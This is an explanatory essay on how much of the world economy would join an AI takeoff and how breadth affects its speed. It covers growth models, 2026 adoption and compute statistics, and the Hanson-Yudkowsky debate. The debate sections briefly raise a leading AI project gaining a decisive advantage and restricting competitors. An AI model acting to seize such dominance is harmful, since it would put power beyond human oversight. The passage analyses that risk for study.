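# What share of the world economy would take part in an AI takeoff, and how that affects its speed

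## What an AI takeoff is and why its breadth matters

An AI takeoff is a period in which artificial intelligence makes technological progress or economic output grow much faster than before. It could begin inside a single company whose AI systems do AI research, or in a few rich countries. It could also run through most of the world economy at once, with farms, hospitals and shipyards all producing far more each year than the year before. The participating share is the fraction of the world economy involved in the takeoff. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether a larger share would make a takeoff faster or slower.

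*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve AI, lists several practical reasons why the speed of a takeoff matters. Moving workers between jobs may cost more when change is faster, as some economists argue happened when Chinese imports displaced American factory workers after 2000. Regulators, courts and legislatures might fall behind. Political elites might suddenly gain power and use it to capture institutions. Breadth affects which of these problems comes first. An acceleration across every industry would affect workers right away, while one inside a single firm would give that firm a large advantage over everyone else and leave most workers in their current jobs for a while.

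### Growth rates and doubling times

World output, which economists also call gross world product, is the value of everything the world produces in a year, after subtracting inflation. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises from one year to the next. Each year's growth builds on the last, so small differences in the rate become large ones, and doubling times make this easier to see. At 2% a year output doubles in about 35 years, at 3% in about 23, at 20% in just under four, and at 30% in about two years and eight months. (For a growth rate *g* the exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). At low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage comes close.)

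*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) compares two records of past growth. Income per person in the frontier economies, the countries with the highest levels of technology and income, has grown about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Over the past ten thousand years, however, the growth rate of world output has risen. It first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the doubling time fell from about 2,300 years to 230 and then to 23. Economists call growth superexponential when the percentage rate rises over time. Another tenfold increase would bring the rate to 30%, Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth".

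The ancient figures are rough, so for the near future Davidson puts more weight on the steady 2%, which is based on better data. Similarly, all the experts in a survey Davidson cites thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average under 5% a year until 2100. However, the survey included no information about the longer record and no mention of AI.

### Where growth comes from

Economists trace growth to three sources: more workers, more machines and better ideas. "Machines" here stands for all capital, including buildings, tools and computers, and "ideas" for technology in the widest sense. A common textbook formula combines them:

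$$Y = A \, L^{0.7} K^{0.3}$$

Here *Y* is output, *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to workers and to owners of capital. If a country doubles its machines and changes nothing else, the formula gives 23% more output. Davidson explains that workers eventually become fully occupied with the machines they already run. A second doubling adds another 23% at twice the expense, so investment in machines cannot sustain growth by itself. If the country doubles both its workers and its machines, output doubles, because it can set up a second copy of every farm and factory.

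Ideas are different because using them does not use them up. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, credits this point to the economist Paul Romer. It gives the example of the chain rule in calculus, which any number of people can apply at once, while a building gets more crowded with each person who moves in. The second copy of the factory can therefore use the same ideas as the first. If the larger economy also pays for more research, output more than doubles.

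According to Davidson, these sources reinforced one another for most of history. Better ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop ended around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as output rose. Investment could still increase the number of machines, but not the number of workers.

AI might change that, because an AI system that does a person's job is labour that factories can make out of chips, electricity and other machines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, asked how cheap such a worker would have to be. In their simplest model technology stands still. The economy saves a share *s* of its output each year and spends the savings partly on ordinary machines and partly on AI workers, at a cost of *c* dollars for each AI system that does as much as one human worker. The long-run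 growth rate then comes out proportional to *s* divided by *c* to the power 0.7. It doubles if saving doubles, and it rises by about 60% if the cost of an AI worker halves. With figures for the American workforce and capital stock, growth passes 30% a year once

$$c \le 150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

Erdil and Besiroglu put *c* at roughly 15,000 dollars, using the price of AI chips in 2023 and a published estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is enough, and Western countries have often saved that much. If chips and machines wore out at 30% a year, the economy would have to save about 40%, as some East Asian countries have done. New ideas would add further growth. Davidson describes the old loop with AI in place of people, where more ideas raise output, more output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. The growth rate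 would then keep rising.

The calculation leaves out the cost of robots. It also assumes broad automation, with AI able to replace the average American worker across the whole economy. Growth models of this kind give explosive growth when AI can do most or all tasks. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) summarises a similar finding by Trammell and Korinek that once the automation of production is extensive enough, machine inputs can become economically self-replicating, meaning roughly that the machines' earnings pay for more machines. Neither result applies directly to an economy in which AI does a tenth of the work. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They leave open how strictly governments will regulate AI and how soon physical bottlenecks, meaning scarce inputs that are hard to replace,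 will limit production.

### Three speeds

Writers on takeoff use "speed" to mean three things: how fast the best AI improves, how fast its use spreads, and how fast world output grows.

Many of the best-known definitions of an AI takeoff measure how quickly AI capabilities advance. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs into three categories by how long they last. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists these as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence, as the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on treaties to restrain AI, uses closer milestones. In its takeoff, a lab going at full speed takes 18 months to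 get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a more economic definition, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. But this definition also measures what AI could do, regardless of whether businesses have adopted it.

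Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to other firms, industries and countries. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Narayanan distinguishes the steps involved: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people adopt the products and adapt their work to them. A large language model belongs to the first step, and a code editor built on it belongs to the second. Narayanan stresses that the gap between models and useful products can be wide.

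Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff by output alone, as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Ajeya Cotra also defined transformative AI in terms of output, as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if everyone used it wherever doing so was profitable. That last condition matters here because it assumes complete diffusion.

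In 2026 the three speeds are far apart. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into one score, and the best model's score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models came out. Models without that feature gained 6 points a year. AI use is also spreading faster than before. The share of people worldwide who use AI rose by 1.2 percentage points from the first half of 2025 to the second, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Among working-age people, it rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in a single quarter, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported Microsoft's next figure as 18.8% in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*. Together, the last two increases amount to about five points a year. If that rate stayed constant, which it seldom does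 in diffusion, it would take another sixteen years for all working-age people to use AI.

World output growth shows no acceleration. It was 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). These figures don't isolate AI's contribution, because the forecast also includes a rise of nearly 41% in oil prices, and IMF economists think the AI boom is offsetting part of the damage. Growth is also coming from fewer countries. In October the IMF counted 32 countries behind 95% of it, down from 54 in April, and attributed the drop to both the war-related supply shock and the uneven demand for AI.

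### Two imagined worlds

Suppose that one AI company's research runs a hundred times faster than today and everything else in the world stays as it is. The company's AI improves extremely fast, but nobody outside can use it, and world output hardly changes. If the company accounts for a thousandth of world output and doubles its production in a year, it adds a tenth of a percentage point to world growth. To add one full point, it would have to grow to eleven times its size in that year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that some forecasters find this combination of fast progress and slow diffusion especially worrying, because people outside the company would have little evidence of what the AI can do until the company decided to release it.

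Suppose instead that every industry in every country grows at 20% a year. World output doubles in under four years and reaches about six times its starting size after ten. If AI is the cause, it must be in use nearly everywhere or spreading quickly. But the best AI need not be improving fast. It could even have stopped improving some years earlier, while farms and hospitals were still working out how to use the AI they had bought.

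These worlds are classified oddly under the two definitions. Four years of 20% growth multiply output by 2.07, so the world of booming industries would count as a slow takeoff for Christiano, as long as output had not already doubled in a single year. By Bostrom's definition it might not be a takeoff at all, if the AI in question never reached human level. The company with the accelerated research could go from human-level AI to superintelligence in days, which Bostrom would call a fast takeoff, before world output had doubled in four years. The Center on Long-Term Risk objects to measuring takeoff speed by output. The single-company case illustrates the objection, because a firm that far ahead might hold a decisive military or political advantage while world output still grew at 3%.

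### How breadth could push speed either way

A takeoff that starts in one company could stay there or draw in suppliers, customers and rivals. Drawing them in would probably speed it up. One company can invest its own revenue and whatever it can borrow, while a world economy that saves a fifth of its output has far more to spend on chips, power stations and robots. More participants also means more people to do the jobs that AI cannot yet do. A company has to pay to train a model only once, however many customers it sells to, so a larger market justifies a larger investment. Ideas do not wear out with use, so a discovery in one firm can raise output in every other firm that learns of it.

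Most of the economy changes slowly. Hospitals need approval for new equipment, builders need permits, and firms keep their old machines until they wear out. Electricity and computers, general-purpose technologies that economists compare with AI, took decades to show up in growth figures. If a tenth of the economy grows at 30% a year and the rest at 2%, the total grows at 4.8%. A takeoff would be slower if it depended on all these industries than if it needed only one company's researchers and chips. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about which case was more likely.

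Slow industries can therefore either delay a takeoff or merely be left out of it. Which happens depends on how much the fast part of the economy has to buy from the slow part, and on whether it can start making those things itself.

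## Ways of counting who takes part, and what they show in 2026

The share of the world economy that takes part in an AI takeoff depends on what one counts. The United States has nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, yet a larger share of people use AI in twenty other countries. Taiwan makes almost all the leading AI chips but trains hardly any of the leading models. A student in Benin may use a chatbot every day without helping to build it or sharing in the money it earns.

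Five measures cover most of what people mean by taking part:

- using AI, measured as the share of people or firms that use it at all;
- having AI do production tasks, measured as the share of an economy's paid work that AI does, ideally weighted by the value of each task;
- supplying inputs, such as chips, data centres, electricity and minerals;
- developing frontier AI, meaning training the most capable models;
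- receiving the income, whether as profits, wages or payments to suppliers.

These kinds of participation affect the speed of a takeoff in different ways. More users bring in more revenue and attract more investment, which pays for chips and research. Output rises when AI does more of the work. Delays in building chips or power stations hold up everything that needs them. The number of developers affects whether one could pull far ahead. The people who receive the income decide how much of it to reinvest.

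### People

The widest count of users comes from Microsoft, which estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 use AI in each of 147 economies. It released its latest report on 21 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). Microsoft's world figure for the second quarter is 18.8%, or about a billion of the little over five billion people in that age group.

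*S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026) lists the United Arab Emirates first at 73.3%, then Singapore at 64.3%, followed by Ireland and France. Ireland, France and Norway are all close to 50%, according to 凤凰网. The United States came 21st with 33.0%. Its rank did not change, which fits MediaPost's headline about an American stall, but its share rose from the 31.3% that Microsoft (2026) gave for the first quarter. South Korea reached 40.6%, a gain of 15 percentage points in a year. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to AI that works better in Asian languages.

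The *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) explains how Microsoft calculates these numbers. The company starts with anonymised data on the use of its own products, then adjusts for people who have no computer and for people who use AI on their phones. The report acknowledges that Microsoft's customers may differ from other people. The adjustments probably matter most in countries where few people own a computer, so the figure for Benin is less reliable than the one for Belgium. The measure also leaves out intensity of use, meaning how much people use a technology once they have it. An occasional user and a programmer who runs AI agents all day each count as one user.

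In the rich countries that Microsoft calls the Global North, 28.8% of working-age people use AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. The gap grew from 10.6 percentage points in late 2025 to 12.1 in the first quarter of 2026 and 12.6 in the second, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide. The ratio between the two rates has hardly changed, though. The South's rate was 57% of the North's in late 2025 and is 56% now, so use has been growing by about the same percentage in both.

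The same figures show where the users live. If a fraction *n* of the world's working-age people are in the North, the world average requires

$$28.8\,n + 16.2\,(1-n) = 18.8$$

which gives *n* ≈ 0.21. The North then contributes about 6 of the 18.8 points, and more than two thirds of all AI users live in the Global South. Most people who use AI are therefore in poorer countries, even though a person in a rich country is much more likely to use it.

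Richer countries generally have higher rates of AI use. The *AI Diffusion Technical Report* found a strong correlation between the share of people who use AI and national income. Google's *Understanding the AI economy* describes the same pattern, with notable exceptions, in data from Google's products. Poorer countries adopt AI later partly because many people there lack internet access. Microsoft's researchers found enough use among people in those countries who are online to suggest substantial unmet demand.

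### Firms and employees

The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% of them used it, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was just over 21% in the second quarter, according to a government working paper reported by TechInformed, a technology news site.

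The measured share of firms using AI doubled from about 9% in the middle of 2025 to 18% around the turn of the year. Some of that increase is real, but a change in the survey question must account for part of it. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements could now answer yes where it might have answered no before.

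Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI by the second quarter of 2026, and the actual share was almost exactly that.

Most American businesses are small, and a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a car manufacturer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. The average firm with AI therefore had about twice as many employees as the average firm without it. The 32% figure is closer to a share of the economy, but it can overstate participation, because a supermarket chain that uses AI only in its marketing department adds all its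 cashiers to the total.

Polls of employees avoid that problem. Gallup found that, as of August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% every day. So the share of American workers who use AI could reasonably be put at a sixth or a half, depending on how often someone has to use it to be counted.

Gallup's 53% is also well above the 32% who worked in firms with AI around the start of the year. Use grew in between, and the two surveys do not cover exactly the same employers. Some of the difference probably also comes from people who use a chatbot at work although their employer hasn't adopted AI. That kind of use may save an occasional hour, but it is less likely to change how the firm produces things, since nobody has reorganised the work around it.

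### Tasks

To measure how much work AI does, researchers have to look at the tasks within jobs. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) did this at Google, using about 15 million anonymised interactions from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, and the interface through which other companies build on Gemini. The interactions come from two weeks in April 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Google's software sorted them into about 4,000 work tasks, 800 occupations and 300 household activities.

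People used AI in 68% of occupations, which together account for 90% of American employment. But in a typical job they used it for only about 21% of the tasks, according to Google's summary as quoted by the website Human Progress. At work, people mostly asked AI for ideas, information or help with something they finished themselves. It was uncommon for AI to do the whole task.

That distinction matters because growth models usually produce a takeoff only if AI can replace workers. An engineer who gets AI help with a report may finish it in half the time, but the firm still needs an engineer for every report. If only work that AI can do without the engineer counts, the participating share is far below 21%, although neither Google's summary nor the Census surveys give a figure for it.

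The sample contains only conversations, with no record of people who had none, so an occupation can appear on the list even if few of its members use AI. It also covers only one company's products. Programmers who do most of their work with another company's coding agent would rarely appear in it, and they may be the workers who have handed over the largest share of their tasks to AI.

Google also found that more than 86% of the interactions took place outside work. People asked about purchases, appliances, taxes and fines. These uses benefit people, but a household that fills in a tax form faster adds almost nothing to measured output.

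### Chips, data centres and power

Computing capacity is distributed across countries very differently from users. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries share the remaining 18%. Researchers usually measure capacity in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of computing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts the world total at 17.1 million.

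Smuggling makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents entered China illegally through 2025, about a third of China's total, but the estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the legal part stays fixed, China would have about 9% to 17% of the world total across that range.

Counting data centres gives a cruder picture. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, but data centres range from small server halls to enormous industrial sites. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, for example, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

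Counting compute by location also gives a different result from counting it by owner. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their machines are abroad, so a country can have a large data centre on its territory and little control over what runs in it. Users can be anywhere with an internet connection, so the Global South, which has more than two thirds of them, needs very few of the chips on its own soil to serve them.

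These shares could change quickly. According to Stanford HAI, world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, about 70% of capacity at any moment is less than a year old, and a country with enough money and electricity could go from almost nothing to a sizeable share in two years. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, considers the American lead fragile for similar reasons. Constraints from grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are tightening in the United States, while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital.

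Further up the supply chain, fewer companies take part. Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon designed many of the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But the supply chain also includes power companies, builders, copper mines and makers of cooling equipment, spread across dozens of countries.

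The Carnegie Endowment expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of American output, and the whole world to spend almost $1 trillion. World output is around $120 trillion a year at market exchange rates, so the worldwide spending would be roughly 0.8% of it.

### Frontier developers

Very few countries train frontier models. The writer Poleg added up the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models and split it by country. As of August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of it. When a model has developers in several countries, Poleg divides its compute equally among them, which, if anything, overstates a junior partner's share.

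Training compute is a reasonable guide to who builds the largest models, but many of the figures are estimates because developers publish less than they used to about how they train their models. A database of notable models also tends to miss systems that companies use internally and never release. Those systems would matter most if a takeoff began with AI research inside one company.

A country or company can own many chips without being a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs. By taking a larger share of that compute, OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their capacity faster than the world total has grown. They cannot do this indefinitely, and within a few years the top labs may use so much of the world's compute that they can grow only as fast as chip production does. Capital spending on AI is already close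 to a trillion dollars a year, so Epoch AI thinks a faster buildout would require dramatic changes in the economy.

This links breadth to speed. If it has the money, a lab that uses 5% of the world's chips can increase its supply tenfold without the chip industry producing any faster. A lab that uses 50% can only double its supply that way. After that it needs more factories, more power stations and more workers to build them, so the share of the economy taking part has to grow with the lab. The exception would be a lab whose progress came mostly from better software on the chips it already had.

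### Income

Revenue is the most obvious measure of who profits from AI, but adding up firms' revenues can count the same money more than once. Suppose customers pay an AI company 100 dollars. The company pays 60 to a cloud provider, which pays 30 to a chip designer, which pays 10 to a chip factory. The four firms' revenues add up to 200 dollars, although customers spent only 100. Economists avoid this double counting by using value added, which is a firm's revenue minus what it buys from other firms. Here the four firms add 40, 30, 20 and 10 dollars, which makes 100. World output is a sum of value added, so a comparison with AI revenue should count only what the final customers paid.

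World output is about 120 trillion dollars, so each 100 billion dollars of final sales is less than 0.1% of it. AI companies would need sales of 1.2 trillion dollars to reach 1%. If their sales matched what the world now spends on computing clusters in a year, they would reach about 0.8%.

American companies receive most of AI developers' revenue. China's six leading AI firms together have about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

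Revenue can also understate how much of the economy takes part. Most countries spend only a few percent of their income on electricity, yet almost everything they produce depends on it. If competition drives the price of AI down towards its cost, AI companies might earn little while the firms that use AI gain a great deal. Some of that gain would become higher profits or wages, and some would go to customers as lower prices. In May 2026, 65% of American employees at organisations with AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, and 17% called the effect extremely positive. However, people are poor judges of their own productivity, and these figures don't show who receives the financial gains.

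### Hard cases

The measures can disagree completely about a single person or firm. Here is how they classify three cases: a German factory that an American AI system runs, a chatbot user in Benin who earns nothing from it, and the suppliers ASML and TSMC. (ASML is a Dutch company and the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the most advanced chips.)

| | Uses AI | AI does production tasks | Supplies inputs | Develops frontier AI | Receives income |
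|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German factory | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, after fees |
| User in Benin | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ASML and TSMC | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes | No | Yes |

Say the factory sells goods worth 100 million euros a year and pays 3 million to the American AI company. Statisticians subtract the 3 million from German output as an imported service and count the rest of the factory's value added as German. If AI allows the factory to double its production, German and world output both rise, so the factory takes part fully when the question is how fast the world economy grows.

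But the factory has almost no influence on how fast AI improves. Its 3 million euros help pay for research, but the American company decides how to spend them. The company could also raise its fee, and the American government could cut off access. If an American company owned the factory as well, the profits would go abroad too. So someone who worries about one country gaining power over the rest has good reason to leave the factory out of the count.

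It is harder to say whether the user in Benin takes part. The user may get better medical information or help with schoolwork, but neither is counted in output if the chatbot is free. Nam reports, though, that users in the Global South concentrate more on learning and skills, while those in the North more often use AI for shopping, searching for information and getting feedback. Skills can raise earnings some years later. This person seems to benefit from AI without yet taking part in a takeoff of output. The same goes for much of the use in rich countries, because little of it happens at work.

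ASML and TSMC would be essential to a takeoff that needed more chips, even if they used no AI themselves. Most of their importance doesn't show up in revenue figures, because no other company could replace them quickly. If TSMC stopped production, every leading lab would soon run short of new chips, whatever it was willing to pay. A takeoff can therefore look local if we count only developers, even though it depends on suppliers in several countries.

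It is hard to know where to stop when counting suppliers. TSMC buys chemicals and electricity, its suppliers buy steel and fuel, and a few steps further back nearly every economy is involved. One solution is to give each firm partial credit. If a copper mine sells 2% of its copper to data centres, 2% of the mine counts as part of the AI supply chain. Economists can trace such links with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Epoch AI used these tables to follow chips through the Chinese and American economies, and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to an interruption in chip supply. Partial credit works well for copper, which has many sellers, but it far understates ASML's role, because the value of ASML's machines is small compared with the value of everything that depends on them.

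### From users to output

Even an accurate share of users is a poor guide to the share of output. In the United States, about 32% of employees use AI every week, and AI use reaches about 21% of the tasks in a typical job. Multiplying the two gives 6.7% of tasks. The result is 3.4% with Gallup's daily users, and 11% with everyone who uses AI at least a few times a year. The calculation is rough because the two figures come from different samples and heavy users tend to have jobs in which AI can do more. It also counts a task as AI work even if AI contributed only a suggestion. Still, the estimated share of tasks is several times smaller than the share of users.

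Users also differ in how much they produce. In a hypothetical world of 100 workers, 20 live in a rich country and each produce 50,000 dollars a year, and 80 live in a poor country and each produce 10,000. They use AI at the rates Microsoft found in the Global North and South, and AI raises each user's output by 10%. About 19 of the 100 workers then use AI, and total output rises by 2.3%. The poor country has 69% of the users but gets 31% of the gain. If all 19 users lived in the rich country, total output would rise by more than 5%.

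The gap between the two shares could close or even reverse over time. A business that AI runs by itself may have no employees for Gallup to survey, and a few thousand such businesses could produce a large part of world output while adding almost nobody to Microsoft's billion users. Surveys of people and firms are useful now because AI mostly works alongside people. If a takeoff began with full automation in a small number of companies, those surveys could miss most of it. Statistics on electricity, chip sales and output would probably show it sooner.

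## Local and global takeoff

In a local takeoff, one project or a small group pulls far ahead of everyone else. In a global takeoff, many firms and countries speed up together, trading with one another and copying each other's ideas. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over which to expect in a long series of blog posts in 2008, and debated it in person three years later. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.)

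Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought AI could make growth far faster than ever before. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might overtake the rest of the world combined, while Hanson expected many competitors to advance more or less together. Before their 2011 debate, 45 people in the audience sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, and many more people were undecided.

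### Who gained from earlier growth transitions

Hanson's case begins with economic history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson divides the human past into three eras, each with a roughly steady growth rate. While people lived by hunting and gathering, their numbers doubled about every 250,000 years. The farming economy doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Growth therefore sped up some 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to somewhere between three weeks and three months. (Hanson puts it at a week to a month, which is faster than these multiples imply.)

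In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson argues that with each new era, the first groups to enter it have gained a smaller advantage over everyone else. Chimpanzees gained nothing when early humans pulled far ahead of them. Farming and industry each began in a few places, but latecomers copied them and also made large gains. Hanson suggests three reasons for the trend.

Each doubling of the economy now spans fewer generations. Suppose other groups take a tenth of a doubling time to come up with a similar innovation. In an economy that doubles every 250,000 years, the first group has 25,000 years, or about a thousand generations, to multiply and take over territory. It has 90 years if the economy doubles every 900 years, and a year and a half if it doubles every 15 years.

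Information also spreads more easily than it used to. If two groups cannot learn from each other, a useful insight spreads only when the descendants of those who have it replace everyone else. Once people can write things down and inspect each other's machines, one group can adopt the other's insight without being replaced.

Finally, interdependent groups find it harder to displace each other, and trade has made larger and larger groups interdependent. Hanson's example is Britain, which started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. Western Europe as a whole gained considerably more relative to outsiders.

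The British example implies that a takeoff spreads among countries that already trade and share ideas closely, and that other countries can fall far behind. In the nineteenth century, most of humanity lived in those other countries. Hanson's conclusion that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality therefore depends on most of the world now being closely connected by trade and shared ideas.

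Hanson concedes that the argument about generations is fragile, because it depends on how long a generation lasts. With AI it might even reverse. A company can copy software in minutes, so an AI could go through many generations even if the economy doubled every month. Information might also spread less freely than in the age of steam. One reader commented on Hanson's post that rivals can usually take a new machine apart to see how it works, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. The trend is also based on only a handful of transitions, most of them too old to have left good records.

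### Why knowledge might stay inside one project

Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the country that knows the most hasn't kept pulling further ahead, even if knowledge helps people gain more knowledge, because knowledge spreads across borders. China's economy was then growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import what richer countries had already worked out. The ancestors of humans, however, kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool.

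AI projects could resemble either pair. Yudkowsky describes two extreme scenarios, and warns that the features of each need not all occur together.

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| Design of the AIs | So different that they cannot use each other's improvements | Similar enough to trade improvements freely |
| Research | Mostly secret | Mostly published or sold |
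| Main source of an AI's progress | Its own changes to itself | The whole economy of AIs and researchers |
| Size of leads | A late jump makes a small lead decisive | Leads stay small and laggards catch up |

Whether a project shares its discoveries depends partly on whether selling them pays better than keeping them secret. A novelist earns more by selling a book to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it private, and Yudkowsky grants that the inventor of a better algorithm may be in the same position. But if an AI can quickly turn one discovery into the next, its owner may do better to keep each discovery secret and use it to make more. Yudkowsky gives an extreme example, which even he finds implausible, of a simple trick that leads to superintelligence within five seconds. No rival is likely to find the trick in that time, so the takeoff would be local no matter how many projects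 there were.

A less extreme version is easy to put into numbers. Suppose two projects follow the same path, with the second a time *T* behind the first, and that their AI's capability doubles every *D*. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

$$2^{T/D}$$

When capability doubles once a year, a seven-day lead makes the leader 1.3% more capable than its nearest follower. When it doubles every day, the same lead makes the leader 128 times as capable. Yudkowsky thinks a leader with that large an advantage could shut down or restrict its competitors. In his argument about generations, Hanson assumes instead that *T* shrinks along with *D*, because whatever speeds up discovery also speeds up copying. If both shrink by the same factor, the leader's advantage stays the same size however fast the takeoff is. The effect of a faster takeoff on the leader's advantage therefore depends largely on whether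 AI would speed up imitation as much as invention.

Yudkowsky expected something closer to the local scenario, mainly because he thought the returns from reinvestment would be very high. He was less sure that AI projects would be unable to share with each other. Chess programs had improved faster once programmers published their code, and this persuaded him that a global takeoff was not completely unthinkable.

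He adds that a takeoff could be global, with thousands of AI firms taking part, and still leave out most people, including most of today's workers. Human brains cannot install a better algorithm, and AIs would usually earn more by investing in each other than in people. Humans might be like the citizens of a country that bans foreign investment, and stay poor while everyone around them grew rich.

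### Trends whose causes change

Hanson calls his method the outside view. He looks at what happened in similar cases instead of imagining in detail how AI might develop. Similarly, people predict more accurately when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year.

Yudkowsky objects that a trend can break when its causes change. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who described it in 1976. For example, lower unemployment had for years gone fairly regularly with higher inflation, but economists had observed this pattern while the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the pattern no longer held.

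Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to computer chips, whose speed doubled about every 18 months for decades. Human engineers designed those chips, and the engineers' brains did not get any faster. If the engineers were programs running on the chips, each doubling would halve the time needed for the next one:

$$18 + 9 + 4.5 + \dots = 36 \text{ months}$$

Yudkowsky claims only that progress should be faster than the old trend when the researchers speed up. Taken literally, the argument implies that computers would become infinitely fast after three years, but he doesn't believe that, since physical limits would intervene much earlier.

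Hanson replied in 2013 that he had never claimed a law of history. He uses the past transitions as a weak starting estimate, to be revised if there is good reason. Dozens of factors that affect growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but growth has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. An AI that can redesign itself would be one more such factor. Hanson would expect it to cause a fourth jump only if established theories of economic growth gave reason to think it was special, and he trusts those theories more than concepts invented for the occasion. He also thinks that all three jumps came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations, which would make an AI that shares nothing an unlikely cause of the next one.

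Much of this exchange is about whether growth would accelerate at all, not who would take part. The calculation about chips applies to ten rival labs as well as to one. In 2011, Hanson himself identified a question more relevant to the dispute over local takeoff: how large are the insights into thinking that nobody has found yet? If a single insight made an AI much better at finding the next, the first lab to have it could keep its lead. But no lab will find more than a fraction of the improvements if progress takes thousands of small ones.

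Hanson's favourite example of small improvements is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated video conferencing, linked documents and the first computer mouse the public had seen. Few inventors have been so far ahead in a technology that so clearly helps to improve itself, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. According to Hanson, the tools still needed thousands of minor refinements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

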